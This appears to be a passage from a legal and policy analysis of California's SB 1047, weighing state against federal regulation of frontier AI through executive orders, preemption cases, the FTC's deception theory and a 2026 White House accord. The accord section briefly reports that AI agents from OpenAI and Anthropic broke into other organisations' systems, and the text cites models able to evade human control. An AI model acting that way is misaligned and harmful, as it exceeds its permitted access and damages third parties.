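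The 2022 law on cyber incidents is the strongest counterexample to Wiener's argument from congressional inaction, because it requires private companies to report security failures to the government. SB 1047 would have required the same of AI developers, with the same 72-hour deadline. Congress passed the 2022 law ten months after a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the East Coast. Congress can evidently act on a technical danger after something has gone badly wrong, but that would be too late for an engineered pandemic.

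Congress can also move quickly without a disaster to prompt it. The Take It Down Act became law less than a year after senators first introduced it. But nearly every state already had a law against sharing intimate images without consent, and almost nobody defended the practice, while frontier safety rules had little precedent and powerful opponents.

OpenAI drew the opposite lesson from history, comparing AI to the telephone and the internet, which it said are "primarily regulated by the federal government". The telephone is a poor example because states such as Wisconsin were regulating telephone companies before Congress gave a federal agency power over them in 1910, and the Communications Act of 1934 left local service to the states. Much of the American law on online privacy and net neutrality is also state law, because Congress has not acted.

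### Silence and pending bills

Critics could reply that Congress may have looked at a subject and decided that rules would be premature. If so, a state that treats the lack of a federal law as a gap is overruling a national decision. Pelosi's statement that Congress was still considering whether to set standards gives this objection some support.

The Supreme Court held in the Puerto Rico gasoline case that a decision by Congress not to regulate binds the states only if Congress writes it into a statute. The lack of a federal law is also weak evidence of what Congress thinks. A bill needs floor time, a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and the president's signature, and it can fail at any of these points even if most members want some kind of rule. In 2024 neither chamber had voted to reject safety duties for frontier developers.

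Opponents' stronger objection was that Congress was still working on the issue. On the day of the veto, Lofgren said in a statement published by the House Science Committee Democrats that "Congress and the Administration are both moving on AI governance". OpenAI wrote that lawmakers had presented "a series of bills to regulate frontier AI models" and named three that it supported.

None of the three federal bills would have regulated frontier models. As OpenAI described them, the Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178) would have given the U.S. AI Safety Institute congressional backing, the CREATE AI Act would have widened access to computing and data for research, and the National Science Foundation AI Education Act would have trained workers. A developer could have skipped safety testing without violating any of them, so passing all three would not have filled the gap that SB 1047 addressed.

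OpenAI could have cited a better example. In April 2024, Mitt Romney and three other senators from both parties proposed a framework for federal oversight of the extreme risks of advanced AI, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. The framework was close to SB 1047's subject, but the senators were still turning it into a bill when Newsom vetoed SB 1047. They didn't introduce their bill until December, about two weeks before that Congress ended.

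Gandhi asked why members of a Congress "mired in gridlock" should obstruct a state that was making progress, and urged them to write a federal law on the same risks instead. He also cited a poll in which 77 percent of likely California voters supported the bill, though that figure doesn't show whether the state or Congress should have passed it.

His criticism was partly unfair, because all nine members he addressed, including Pelosi, were in the House minority and could not have passed a bill on their own. But this also weakened the case for waiting, since they were asking California to rely on Congress when they did not control its agenda.

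### Whether state law delays federal law

An early state law might make a federal one less likely. If California's rule already protects most people, members of Congress may feel less need to act, and the country could be left with a second-best rule for a long time. A state law might also make a federal one more likely by giving companies a reason to ask for a national standard.

Suppose Congress has the same chance, p, of passing a good law each year. A state law would provide a share, s, of the federal law's yearly benefit and change the annual chance of federal action to q. On average, the country would lose the full benefit for 1/p years without the state law, or a share 1 − s of it for 1/q years with it. The state law is better if q is greater than (1 − s) × p.

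If a federal law would be worth $50 million a year to the country and has a 20 percent chance of passing each year, the expected wait is five years and the expected loss is $250 million. If a state law provides 70 percent of the benefit but halves the chance of federal action, the expected wait doubles to ten years, but the loss falls to $15 million a year, or $150 million in total, so the state law is still worth having. If it provides only 30 percent of the benefit, the loss is $35 million a year, or $350 million over ten years, and California should have waited.

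SB 1047 would have covered nearly every large American developer, so people who thought its duties useful should have seen it as a fairly good substitute for a federal law. For them, the risk that it would delay Congress was a weak reason to oppose it. For people who thought the bill would do more harm than good, any delay in federal legislation would have made matters worse.

The evidence on how state laws affect Congress is mixed. California's exhaust rules led carmakers to ask for a national standard, while its privacy law gave the state's members of Congress a reason to oppose a federal privacy law in 2022. In October 2024 Bloomberg Law reported that the veto of SB 1047 had renewed calls for Congress to act. That month Tony Samp, a lawyer at DLA Piper, told Roll Call to expect "a growing chorus of calls" for federal legislation because of the AI bills Newsom had signed. If both a veto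 and a signature lead to calls for federal law, such calls are weak evidence of which one speeds up federal legislation.

The bills of 2026 offer slightly better evidence. The House's FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, uses the same computing threshold as the state laws and covers the same main subjects: transparency, audits and incident reports. State laws seem to have influenced what Congress considered. It is harder to tell whether they made Congress more likely to pass such a bill, because voters were also becoming more worried about AI. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate.

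### What became of the 2024 predictions

All three bills that OpenAI cited lapsed when the Congress ended on 3 January 2025, as did Romney's. Some members reintroduced them. In mid-2026 Roll Call reported that the House Science Committee had approved a measure on a federal AI security centre, which suggests that the idea behind S. 4178 was still at the committee stage almost two years later. The other half of Lofgren's prediction was further from coming true, since President Trump revoked EO 14110, the main federal measure on AI, in January 2025.

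Her prediction was partly right. Congress did act, but on harms she thought more urgent than the ones that concerned Wiener. Her first letter had listed non-consensual deepfakes among the proven harms that SB 1047 ignored, and the Take It Down Act addressed them eight months after the veto.

The new Congress spent more effort on stopping state frontier AI laws than on replacing them. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to keep a moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed, so the vote doesn't show that 99 senators wanted states to regulate AI. But Congress did decline a clear opportunity to stop states from doing so.

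Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported in November that Republican leaders were again seeking support for preemption language, which they hoped to attach to the annual defence bill. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had co-chaired the House task force on AI, said on 3 December that the provision "was not going to get in", according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Rep. Calls for Guardrails as Preemption Fight Shapes AI Talks* (2025). Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December, and Congress finished the defence bill later that month without the provision.

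Lieu, a member of Congress, accepted that a patchwork of state laws was inefficient and did not oppose preemption in principle. But he made the same argument as Wiener, saying that state law "can't simply be replaced with nothing" and that states were justified in acting until Congress set a standard. Wiener was blunter in February 2026. Route Fifty's *California senator dings 'ham handed' approach to AI preemption* quotes him calling it "absurd" for Congress to refuse to act while also forbidding the states to.

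Congress became more active on AI in 2026, and by September members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote the industry, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Yet in December Keith still described states as regulating "in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation". *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) notes that none of the main attempts to override state AI laws over the previous year was a statute. More than two years after the veto, three states had frontier AI safety laws, but the federal government had none.

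Wiener's forecast has therefore proved more accurate than Lofgren's or OpenAI's. Two years is a short time in federal lawmaking, though, and the 72-hour rule for cyber incidents shows how quickly a shock can change what Congress will pass. For the fifteen months between the veto and January 2026, when SB 53 took effect, no American statute specifically regulated the safety of frontier models. Anyone who valued the protection SB 1047 offered went without it during that time, and Congress did not pass a law to replace it.

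The White House has also opposed a state bill when it had no federal standard to offer in its place. In February 2026, it wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill on frontier safety plans, which had cleared a House committee without dissent. The bill then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

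### The incoming Congress

The November 2026 elections may change the third premise. Lau and colleagues put the incoming Democratic majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Wiener will also join the House, having won the San Francisco seat from which Pelosi is retiring (Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026)).

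These majorities are still too small to pass a law without Republican help, because Senate Democrats will be four votes short of the 60 needed to end debate. Overriding a Trump veto would take 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least 31 or so Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. There are obstacles among Democrats too, as some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House committee on AI to protect their own committees' authority. Lau and colleagues concluded that states might move faster than Congress.

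Wiener seems to agree that the outcome is uncertain. Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026) reports that he called himself only "cautiously optimistic" about Congress, citing its poor record on technology. He had hoped it would act decisively before the end of the year but saw no sign that it would.

### Whether state law should lapse when Congress acts

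If California may regulate frontier AI because Congress has not, that justification ends once Congress passes an adequate law. Wiener seemed to accept this in 2024, when he said he would welcome a strong federal statute that preempted his bill.

Fiefia's position depends on the same reasoning. At a panel in December 2026 he said that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states kept subjects such as deepfakes, fraud and children's safety (Keith). Yet his bill required frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill is consistent with that division if he sees such state laws as a stopgap on a subject that belongs to Congress.

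It is less clear when Congress has done enough. A law on deepfakes would not count, because it would not reduce the danger from frontier models. A moratorium on state laws would be constitutional, but it would not satisfy Lieu, because it would end the state law without addressing that danger. A weak federal law on frontier models is a harder case. If Congress considered stricter duties and rejected them, a state that kept its own would be contradicting a national decision and could no longer claim to be filling a gap.

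SB 1047's preemption clause added nothing to the Supremacy Clause, so the bill did not settle whether its duties would end once Congress acted. If Congress had passed a safety law that did not mention the states, and developers could have obeyed both laws, SB 1047 would probably have stayed in force. A bill justified only by federal inaction would have needed a clause ending its duties once comparable federal ones took effect, or an expiry date that required the legislature to vote on renewing it. New York and Illinois came closer to this by letting their regulators accept compliance with equivalent federal rules.

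The 2022 fight over privacy gives critics reason to doubt that a state would willingly give up its law. Wiener now opposes broad preemption and says states serve as laboratories (Newsroom America), an argument that would justify state laws even after Congress acts. In 2024 he offered to defer to a strong federal law, but Congress has not passed one, so he has not necessarily changed his mind. The incoming House may test that offer, though Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat rewriting the FRONTIER Act, has proposed a federal floor that would leave stricter state laws standing (Broadband Breakfast). Wiener could vote for it without giving up any California law.

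## Executive Order 14110 and the case for relying on federal agencies

Congress had not passed a frontier AI law by 2024, but the executive branch had begun to act. President Biden signed EO 14110 on 30 October 2023, and the order was the best evidence SB 1047's opponents had that the federal government was already addressing the issue. When the U.S. Chamber of Commerce complained that the bill would duplicate federal efforts, it was probably referring to the order and the agency work that followed.

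### What the order required

Most of the order instructed federal agencies. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, describes it as applying mainly to the government. The chief exception was section 4.2, in which Biden used the Defense Production Act to collect information from AI developers. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, describes that act as a Cold War law that gives the president powers to ensure national defence.

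The reporting duty covered companies developing or planning to develop "dual-use foundation models". *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the order's text in the Federal Register, defines these as large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health. Its examples are models that help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automate cyberattacks or evade human control. Models met this definition even if their developers had added safeguards. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure SB 1047 also used. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

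These companies had to tell the Commerce Department what they were training or planned to train, who held the model weights and how they protected them. They also had to report results from red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and describe any safety measures they had taken. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second had to report its location and capacity. At its theoretical maximum speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

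Executive Order 14110 gave NIST 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to write guidelines for red-team tests. On that day the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) said agencies had completed all the 270-day tasks on schedule. The guidance on misuse of dual-use models was still only a draft, which Wiener cited in his reply to Lofgren.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute, which the administration set up within NIST days after Biden signed the order, wrote that draft. The institute also tested models, but it could not compel companies to provide them. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. NIST announced the agreements on 29 August 2024, the day the State Senate gave SB 1047 its final approval. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not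 provide for public transparency about the tests or cover every frontier company.

### Where the order and the bill overlapped

| | EO 14110 | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological-sequence models, until Commerce set others | 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing |
| Reporting | Training plans, protection of weights and test results, to Commerce | Safety incidents within 72 hours and a yearly compliance statement, to the state; a redacted protocol, to the public |
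| Testing | Report results, using NIST guidance once it existed | Assess the model before release; yearly outside audit |
| Mitigation | Describe any measures taken | Take reasonable care; no release if an unreasonable risk remained |
| Shutdown | No duty | Be able to stop training and every copy under the developer's control |
| Enforcement | Federal government, under the Defense Production Act | Attorney General, in court |
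| Penalties | Up to $10,000 or a year in prison for wilfully failing to report | Up to 10 percent of training compute cost, then 30 percent, where a violation caused harm or an imminent threat; also damages |

The order and SB 1047 overlapped mostly in testing and reporting. A developer above both thresholds would have documented its tests for both the federal and state governments, and an operator of a large cluster would have dealt with both. The Chamber had only a small point here, because the reports had different contents: SB 1047 required developers to report accidents, while the order required them to report their training plans.

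If a developer's tests showed that its new model could guide a non-expert through making a dangerous pathogen, EO 14110 required the company to report this to the Commerce Department, along with any measures it had taken. If it had taken none, it could say so and release the model the next day without breaching section 4.2. SB 1047 would have forbidden the release until the company had reduced the risk to a reasonable level. The bill, unlike the order, would also have protected employees who warned the state.

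The order therefore made little of SB 1047 redundant. The order's defenders could more plausibly have argued for gathering information before regulating, since officials who had read a year or two of test results would write better rules than legislators could in 2024. That argument supports delay, and it depends on the reports continuing long enough for officials to learn from them.

### Why an order was a weak substitute for a statute

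A president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to create legal duties. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills during the Korean War because he had neither. The Defense Production Act lets a president demand information from industry, but it does not make a developer liable for careless training. Biden could not have made EO 14110 a federal equivalent of SB 1047 by adding provisions to it, and some critics doubted that the Defense Production Act authorized even routine reports on commercial software.

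Executive orders have practical advantages. Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports, while SB 1047 took about a year to go from outline to veto. The department could also have changed the computing threshold whenever it went out of date. But a president can also cancel an order quickly.

President Trump revoked EO 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and 113 days after Newsom's veto. The order had lasted less than fifteen months. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have required developers to report quarterly, but had not finalized it. The most advanced models of mid-2024 appear to have been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, so the order probably covered very few finished models. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, the revocation would not have affected the bill's duties.

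The compulsory reports on training, model weights and computing clusters ended with the order, and the functions that survived were mostly voluntary. NIST's risk-management framework remained because it came from a 2020 statute. The AI Safety Institute stayed open, but in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He made it the industry's main contact in government for voluntary testing and told it to concentrate on national-security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

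### A voluntary review, and a compulsory pause

Trump's EO 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, revived part of EO 14110's purpose. It asks companies to let the government examine advanced models for 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Defense One (2026) reported that an earlier outline had proposed 90 days and that the final version forbids agencies to impose licensing or preclearance. Agencies were to use a classified test of cyber capabilities to decide which models qualify. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria were too narrow or if 30 days proved too short.

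The administration then decided not to publish the review framework. Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calling that decision "baffling" and objecting to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The public and state legislatures therefore cannot tell what a model has to pass, which makes it harder for a legislature to judge whether its own law would add anything.

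An episode that same June supports the case for federal agencies better than anything in EO 14110. According to Fortune, the government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models off the market by putting them under export controls, then worked with the company on security before they returned. Federal officials stopped the distribution of a frontier model within weeks, without a frontier AI statute, while California's attorney general would have had to persuade a judge. But this power comes from export law, and officials decide when to use it. A developer could not have known in advance what standard it had to meet, and another administration might have left the models on sale.

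### Executive power turned against state law

In 2024, opponents of SB 1047 cited federal executive action as a reason for California to hold back. By the end of 2025, the federal executive was directly trying to stop states from regulating AI. EO 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), which Trump signed on 11 December, announces a policy of keeping American AI dominant through a "minimally burdensome" national framework.

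The order gave several departments work to do:

- The Attorney General had 30 days to create a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws, including any that force developers to disclose information in breach of the First Amendment.
- States on that list would lose some money from the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment (BEAD) programme, which Congress created in 2021 to extend internet access. The condition covers "non-deployment" funds, the money not spent on building connections.
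- The FCC would consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that overrides conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, would explain when federal law displaces state rules that alter a model's "truthful outputs".
- White House advisers would draft a preemption statute for Congress.

The disclosure provisions matter most for SB 53 and the laws modelled on it, but the order's example of a bad law was Colorado's act on algorithmic discrimination.

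Attorney General Pam Bondi announced the task force on 9 January 2026. In April the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado, but there has been no ruling on the merits. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the department has since folded the task force into a larger body, announced in November, that also handles criminal enforcement and misuse of AI by foreign states.

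The order did not stop states from regulating AI. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that they were increasingly doing so, and Illinois enacted its frontier law the following month. The White House had more success in Utah, where Fiefia's bill failed after the White House sent a letter to the Senate's leader. The letter was political pressure within the president's own party and needed no legal authority.

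### Why an order cannot preempt a state statute

An executive order displaces state law only when the president is using a power that the Constitution, a treaty or a federal law gives him, because the Supremacy Clause gives priority only to those three. The Supreme Court applied that limit in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). President George W. Bush had told state courts to comply with a ruling of the International Court of Justice on Mexican prisoners, and Texas refused. The Court sided with Texas because neither the treaties nor any statute gave the president power to set aside the state's rules of criminal procedure. Presidents have somewhat more room in foreign affairs, where the Court has let certain executive agreements with other countries override state law.

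Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, was correct when he wrote that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws (Broadband Breakfast). EO 14365 does not claim to cancel any of them. It uses other methods, each of which needs support from some other law.

Litigation is the most conventional route. The federal government can sue a state, as the Obama administration did over Arizona's immigration law, and a judge then decides. An executive order can supply lawyers and choose targets, but it cannot create new legal grounds for winning. Against a frontier safety law, the task force could invoke the dormant Commerce Clause and perhaps the First Amendment. It would have little basis for arguing that the law conflicts with federal rules, because there are hardly any.

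Federal agencies can preempt state law through regulations, but only within the authority Congress gave them, which is why the FCC could not stop California's net neutrality law. To preempt state AI laws, the FCC would have to find authority over AI developers in a 1934 statute written for telephones and radio. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, which makes that harder.

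Conditions on grants would not preempt state law, since a state could keep its law and lose the money. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court held that Congress may attach clear conditions that relate to a programme's purpose, and it upheld a cut in highway money for states with a drinking age below 21. Agencies have no such power of their own. In *San Francisco v. Trump* (2018), the Ninth Circuit held that the president could not withhold grants from cities over their immigration policies without authorisation from Congress. Lawyers would therefore argue over whether the 2021 broadband law allows a condition about AI. EO 14365 tries to connect AI regulation to broadband by having the Commerce Department explain how fragmented AI rules threaten broadband projects, and it limits the condition to what federal law permits.

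The remaining route is a statute, which the order also seeks. Congress could preempt SB 53 in a sentence.

### The FTC's theory of deception

The FTC (2026) announced its proposed policy statement on 1 July, almost four months after the order's deadline. Both commissioners voted to seek comment. They reason that consumers expect AI systems to be accurate, so a company that steers its model towards an undisclosed ideological aim breaks federal law by deceiving them. They conclude that a state law requiring such steering is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts", because the company cannot obey both governments.

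The argument has a gap, because a company may be able to avoid deceiving anyone by truthfully describing its model's aims, according to the summary of the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). If disclosure is enough, the company can comply with both the state law and the federal ban on deception by telling its customers what the model aims to do. The commission's main example had also weakened, because Colorado had replaced its 2024 act in May, before it took effect.

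Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* notes that the proposed statement is guidance, not a rule, which further limits its force. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave no weight to the Food and Drug Administration's claim, in the introduction to a regulation, that its approval of drug labels barred state lawsuits. A judge would probably treat the FTC's statement similarly and decide independently whether a conflict exists. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, argued in its comments that the commission could not preempt laws that Congress had left alone and that judging the accuracy of AI outputs would violate the First Amendment.

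Frontier safety laws mostly fall outside the theory. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's note *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026), blocking illegal content and preventing cyberattacks raise no issue for the FTC. The commission would therefore accept a developer training a model to refuse help with malware, whether to comply with SB 1047 or for its own reasons. The FTC's policy statement was still a proposal in late November 2026.

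### The administration's case for one national policy

A uniform policy may still be better despite these legal weaknesses. EO 14365 argues that fifty sets of rules make compliance harder, especially for start-ups, and that some states force their own values into models or regulate beyond their borders. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls the result "inconsistent and costly". Courts have agreed that some state laws in other industries reach too far, and the economics of spillovers favours a national rule for a product that developers cannot divide by state.

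Voters in every state help choose the president, who can therefore also claim a better mandate than a state legislature to decide for the whole country. The administration has not asked for total preemption. Its order rules out proposing to override state laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure or a state's own purchases of AI, and in the FCC provision the administration accepts that a federal disclosure standard might be worth having. It presents the lawsuits and funding conditions as a stopgap "until such a national standard exists".

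The argument about start-ups has little force against the frontier laws, because their main duties fall only on large developers. EO 14365 also contains nothing on weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A national policy of having no frontier rules is reasonable if one thinks such rules are premature, and the president may argue for it. But making that policy binding on California requires a statute, and the Senate had rejected a moratorium five months before the order.

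### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a one-page accord on frontier safety, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists four commitments: internal controls on dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, a team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor, and a committee of independent directors to oversee these measures.

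Trump called his "super intelligence" accord with AI companies "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. Biden had also relied on voluntary commitments and got them from more companies, sixteen by July 2024. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) describes promises of security testing before release, partly by independent experts. Trump's accord goes further on audits and company boards.

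The yearly outside audit was also part of SB 1047, which OpenAI and Meta opposed. Two years later, both companies voluntarily promised an external audit in an accord signed at the White House, though it sets no yearly schedule. They did not promise to withhold a dangerous model, report incidents to the government or protect employees who raise concerns. If a company publicly promises an audit and never commissions one, the FTC might have a case for consumer deception, but nobody has tested whether this applies to a statement signed at the White House.

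Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and specifies no common testing method. The companies are to agree on standards among themselves at regular meetings, and Crowell & Moring warns that this may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. Congress could remove that risk by writing the standards into law. As quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the accord says only that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps". California acted sooner on auditors, when Newsom signed legislation in October to create a process for validating them.

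## Frontier AI as a national-security matter

No state could have used export controls, as the federal government did in June 2026, to take two Anthropic models off the market. Opponents of SB 1047 had argued two years earlier that powers and knowledge of this kind made frontier AI a federal subject. OpenAI (2024) made the case most fully in its letter to Wiener of 21 August, signed by Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer. Kwon's heading for the main passage was "National security matters should be regulated at the federal level", and under it and elsewhere in the letter he gave four separate reasons:

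- Federal agencies know the most about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and can manage a crisis that crosses borders.
- Specialists are scarce, so states that hire them would weaken the federal agencies.
- The federal government makes international agreements and controls exports and foreign investment.
- One national policy would help the United States stay ahead of China and shape global standards.

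He left some other work to the states, such as dealing with deepfakes and bias in hiring, and helping to build data centres and power plants.

Business groups made parts of the same case. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *CA SB 1047 Veto Request Coalition* (2024), fourteen of them told Newsom that these were "global issues warranting federal solutions". But they offered to support a Californian order or bill the following year, built on the U.S. AI Safety Institute's standards, so they thought the state could still regulate the subject. U.S. Chamber of Commerce lobbyists complained of duplication but made no national-security argument.

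Eight groups took nearly the opposite view of the danger in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), which called the harms in the bill "entirely theoretical". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group signed both letters. An opponent could combine the two positions by arguing that no law is needed unless the danger is real, in which case the law should be federal. The claim that the law should be federal would still need its own support, because doubting the danger does not support it.

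### Subjects that both governments regulate

Kwon's heading treats "national security" as excluding the states. Wiener's *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* described the same harms as risks to "national security and public safety", and public safety is an ordinary responsibility of state government. An engineered pathogen released in Los Angeles, for example, would be an attack on the United States and would also fill California's hospitals.

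States have long regulated subjects with this double character. In 1999 California made it a crime to possess or make a weapon of mass destruction without lawful authority, which was already a federal crime. After the attacks of 2001, Congress set up a programme to protect chemical plants from terrorists and let states impose stricter security rules on the same plants, unless the two sets of rules actually conflicted. New Jersey already had its own security rules. Congress let the federal programme lapse in July 2023, which left state law as one of the few sources of binding security rules for those plants.

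Federal and state governments similarly divide responsibility for securing the electricity grid. In April 2013 gunmen fired on a substation near San Jose and disabled much of its equipment. Federal regulators ordered better protection for the main transmission network, and California's legislature told the state utilities commission to address the security of local distribution lines.

Local officials sometimes find a danger before federal agencies do. In December 2022 a code enforcement officer in Reedley, a small Californian city, noticed a garden hose running through a warehouse wall and discovered an unlicensed laboratory holding vials labelled with the names of dangerous pathogens. A House committee later criticised the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for responding poorly to the city's requests for help.

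State regulation of chemical plants, power lines and laboratories shows that a connection with terrorism or war has never been enough, by itself, to remove a subject from state control. But these facilities stay in one place, while people use a model in every state, so the examples do not resolve the objections about spillovers or interstate commerce.

### What the nuclear precedent shows

Nuclear power is the hardest example for supporters of state regulation, because the federal government did exclude the states from regulating nuclear safety. In *Pacific Gas & Electric* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on new plants only as an economic measure. If AI could help people build nuclear weapons, regulating AI safety might seem to be an exclusively federal matter too.

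The Court based its decision on statutes. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the federal government a monopoly on nuclear technology. In 1954 Congress let private companies build reactors under licences from a federal commission that controlled their safety. In 1959 it allowed the commission to hand regulation of some radioactive materials to states that signed an agreement, while keeping reactor safety for itself. The Court concluded that the federal government had occupied "the entire field of nuclear safety concerns", except for what Congress had expressly given to the states. States kept their power to decide whether to build a plant, where to put it and what to charge for electricity.

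Later cases followed the same statutory boundary. Karen Silkwood, who worked at a plutonium plant in Oklahoma, was contaminated with plutonium in 1974. A jury applying Oklahoma law awarded her estate $10 million in punitive damages. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that federal safety regulation did not rule out such an award, because Congress had assumed that state-law remedies would continue. In *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019), the Court let Virginia ban uranium mining because Congress had given the federal nuclear commission authority over uranium only after it leaves the ground.

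In 2024 no federal statute did for frontier AI what the nuclear statutes did for reactors. OpenAI could have argued that Congress ought to pass one, but *Pacific Gas & Electric* gave California no reason to act as if it already had. The nuclear statutes also replaced state safety rules with a federal regulator that could refuse a licence, whereas Kwon asked the state to withdraw when no federal body could refuse permission to release a model. *Silkwood* also weakens his argument, because SB 1047's central duty, to take reasonable care, was much closer to the state tort law that survived in that case than to state reactor licensing, which did not survive.

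The government invented nuclear weapons and kept the knowledge secret, whereas companies developed frontier AI. Wiener's letter to Lofgren quoted the former national security adviser Susan Rice, who said there had never been a case in which the most dangerous technology "resides entirely in the private sector". That is a reason for regulation at either the state or federal level, and it is also why exclusive federal authority could not simply be assumed.

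### Expertise about weapons

Kwon had a stronger argument when he said that federal agencies know more about weapons. Information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret by law from the moment someone produces it, even in a private laboratory. To find out whether its models gave away such information, Anthropic turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's warheads. No California agency could have run that test. Lehane made the same point to Newsom in 2025, writing that federal and international bodies could do testing "that a state simply cannot do", because such testing requires sensitive information and national-security expertise.

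SB 1047, however, left the testing to developers, and the state would judge afterwards whether they had taken reasonable care. Courts make such judgments about surgery and aircraft design by hearing expert witnesses, who may work anywhere in the country.

Secrecy could still have caused trouble in court. Suppose a developer released a model because it had passed a classified federal safety test, someone then used the model in an attack, and California sued. The developer's best evidence would be a report that neither the jury nor the state's lawyers could read. The Department of Homeland Security arranges federal security clearances for some state officials so that they can receive warnings about terrorism, but a public trial cannot limit evidence to people with clearances. The bill seems to have had no procedure for handling such evidence, and a federal law could have provided one more easily.

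Two retired defence officials supported SB 1047, while OpenAI saw state action as a threat to national security. In Wiener's press release, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who had run the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, praised the bill for addressing "at the state level" the most dangerous near-term risks to civil society and national security. He said it continued what Biden's executive order had begun. Payment Expert (2024) names the other supporter as Andrew Weber, a former Assistant Secretary of Defense for nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes. Wiener argued that requiring companies to test for catastrophic harm "can only strengthen our national security".

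Shanahan and Weber had held the kind of job that Kwon thought qualified someone to judge these risks. Their support is good evidence that the bill's duties made sense to specialists, but weaker evidence about who should impose them, because their published statements did not compare a state law with a federal one. They also no longer spoke for any agency, but Kwon cited only members of Congress who opposed the bill, and no defence or intelligence agency. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener on this point but rejected his bill.

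The argument about scarce specialists was much weaker after the legislature removed the proposed Frontier Model Division. *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024), from the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) and the Consumer Technology Association, made a more practical version of the argument. It proposed that California rely on the U.S. AI Safety Institute for experts and computing power, which would also save the state money. That is a sensible way to organise testing, and SB 1047 was compatible with it. If the institute had tested a model and found a danger, a court applying the bill could have asked what the developer did about the result, unless the result was classified.

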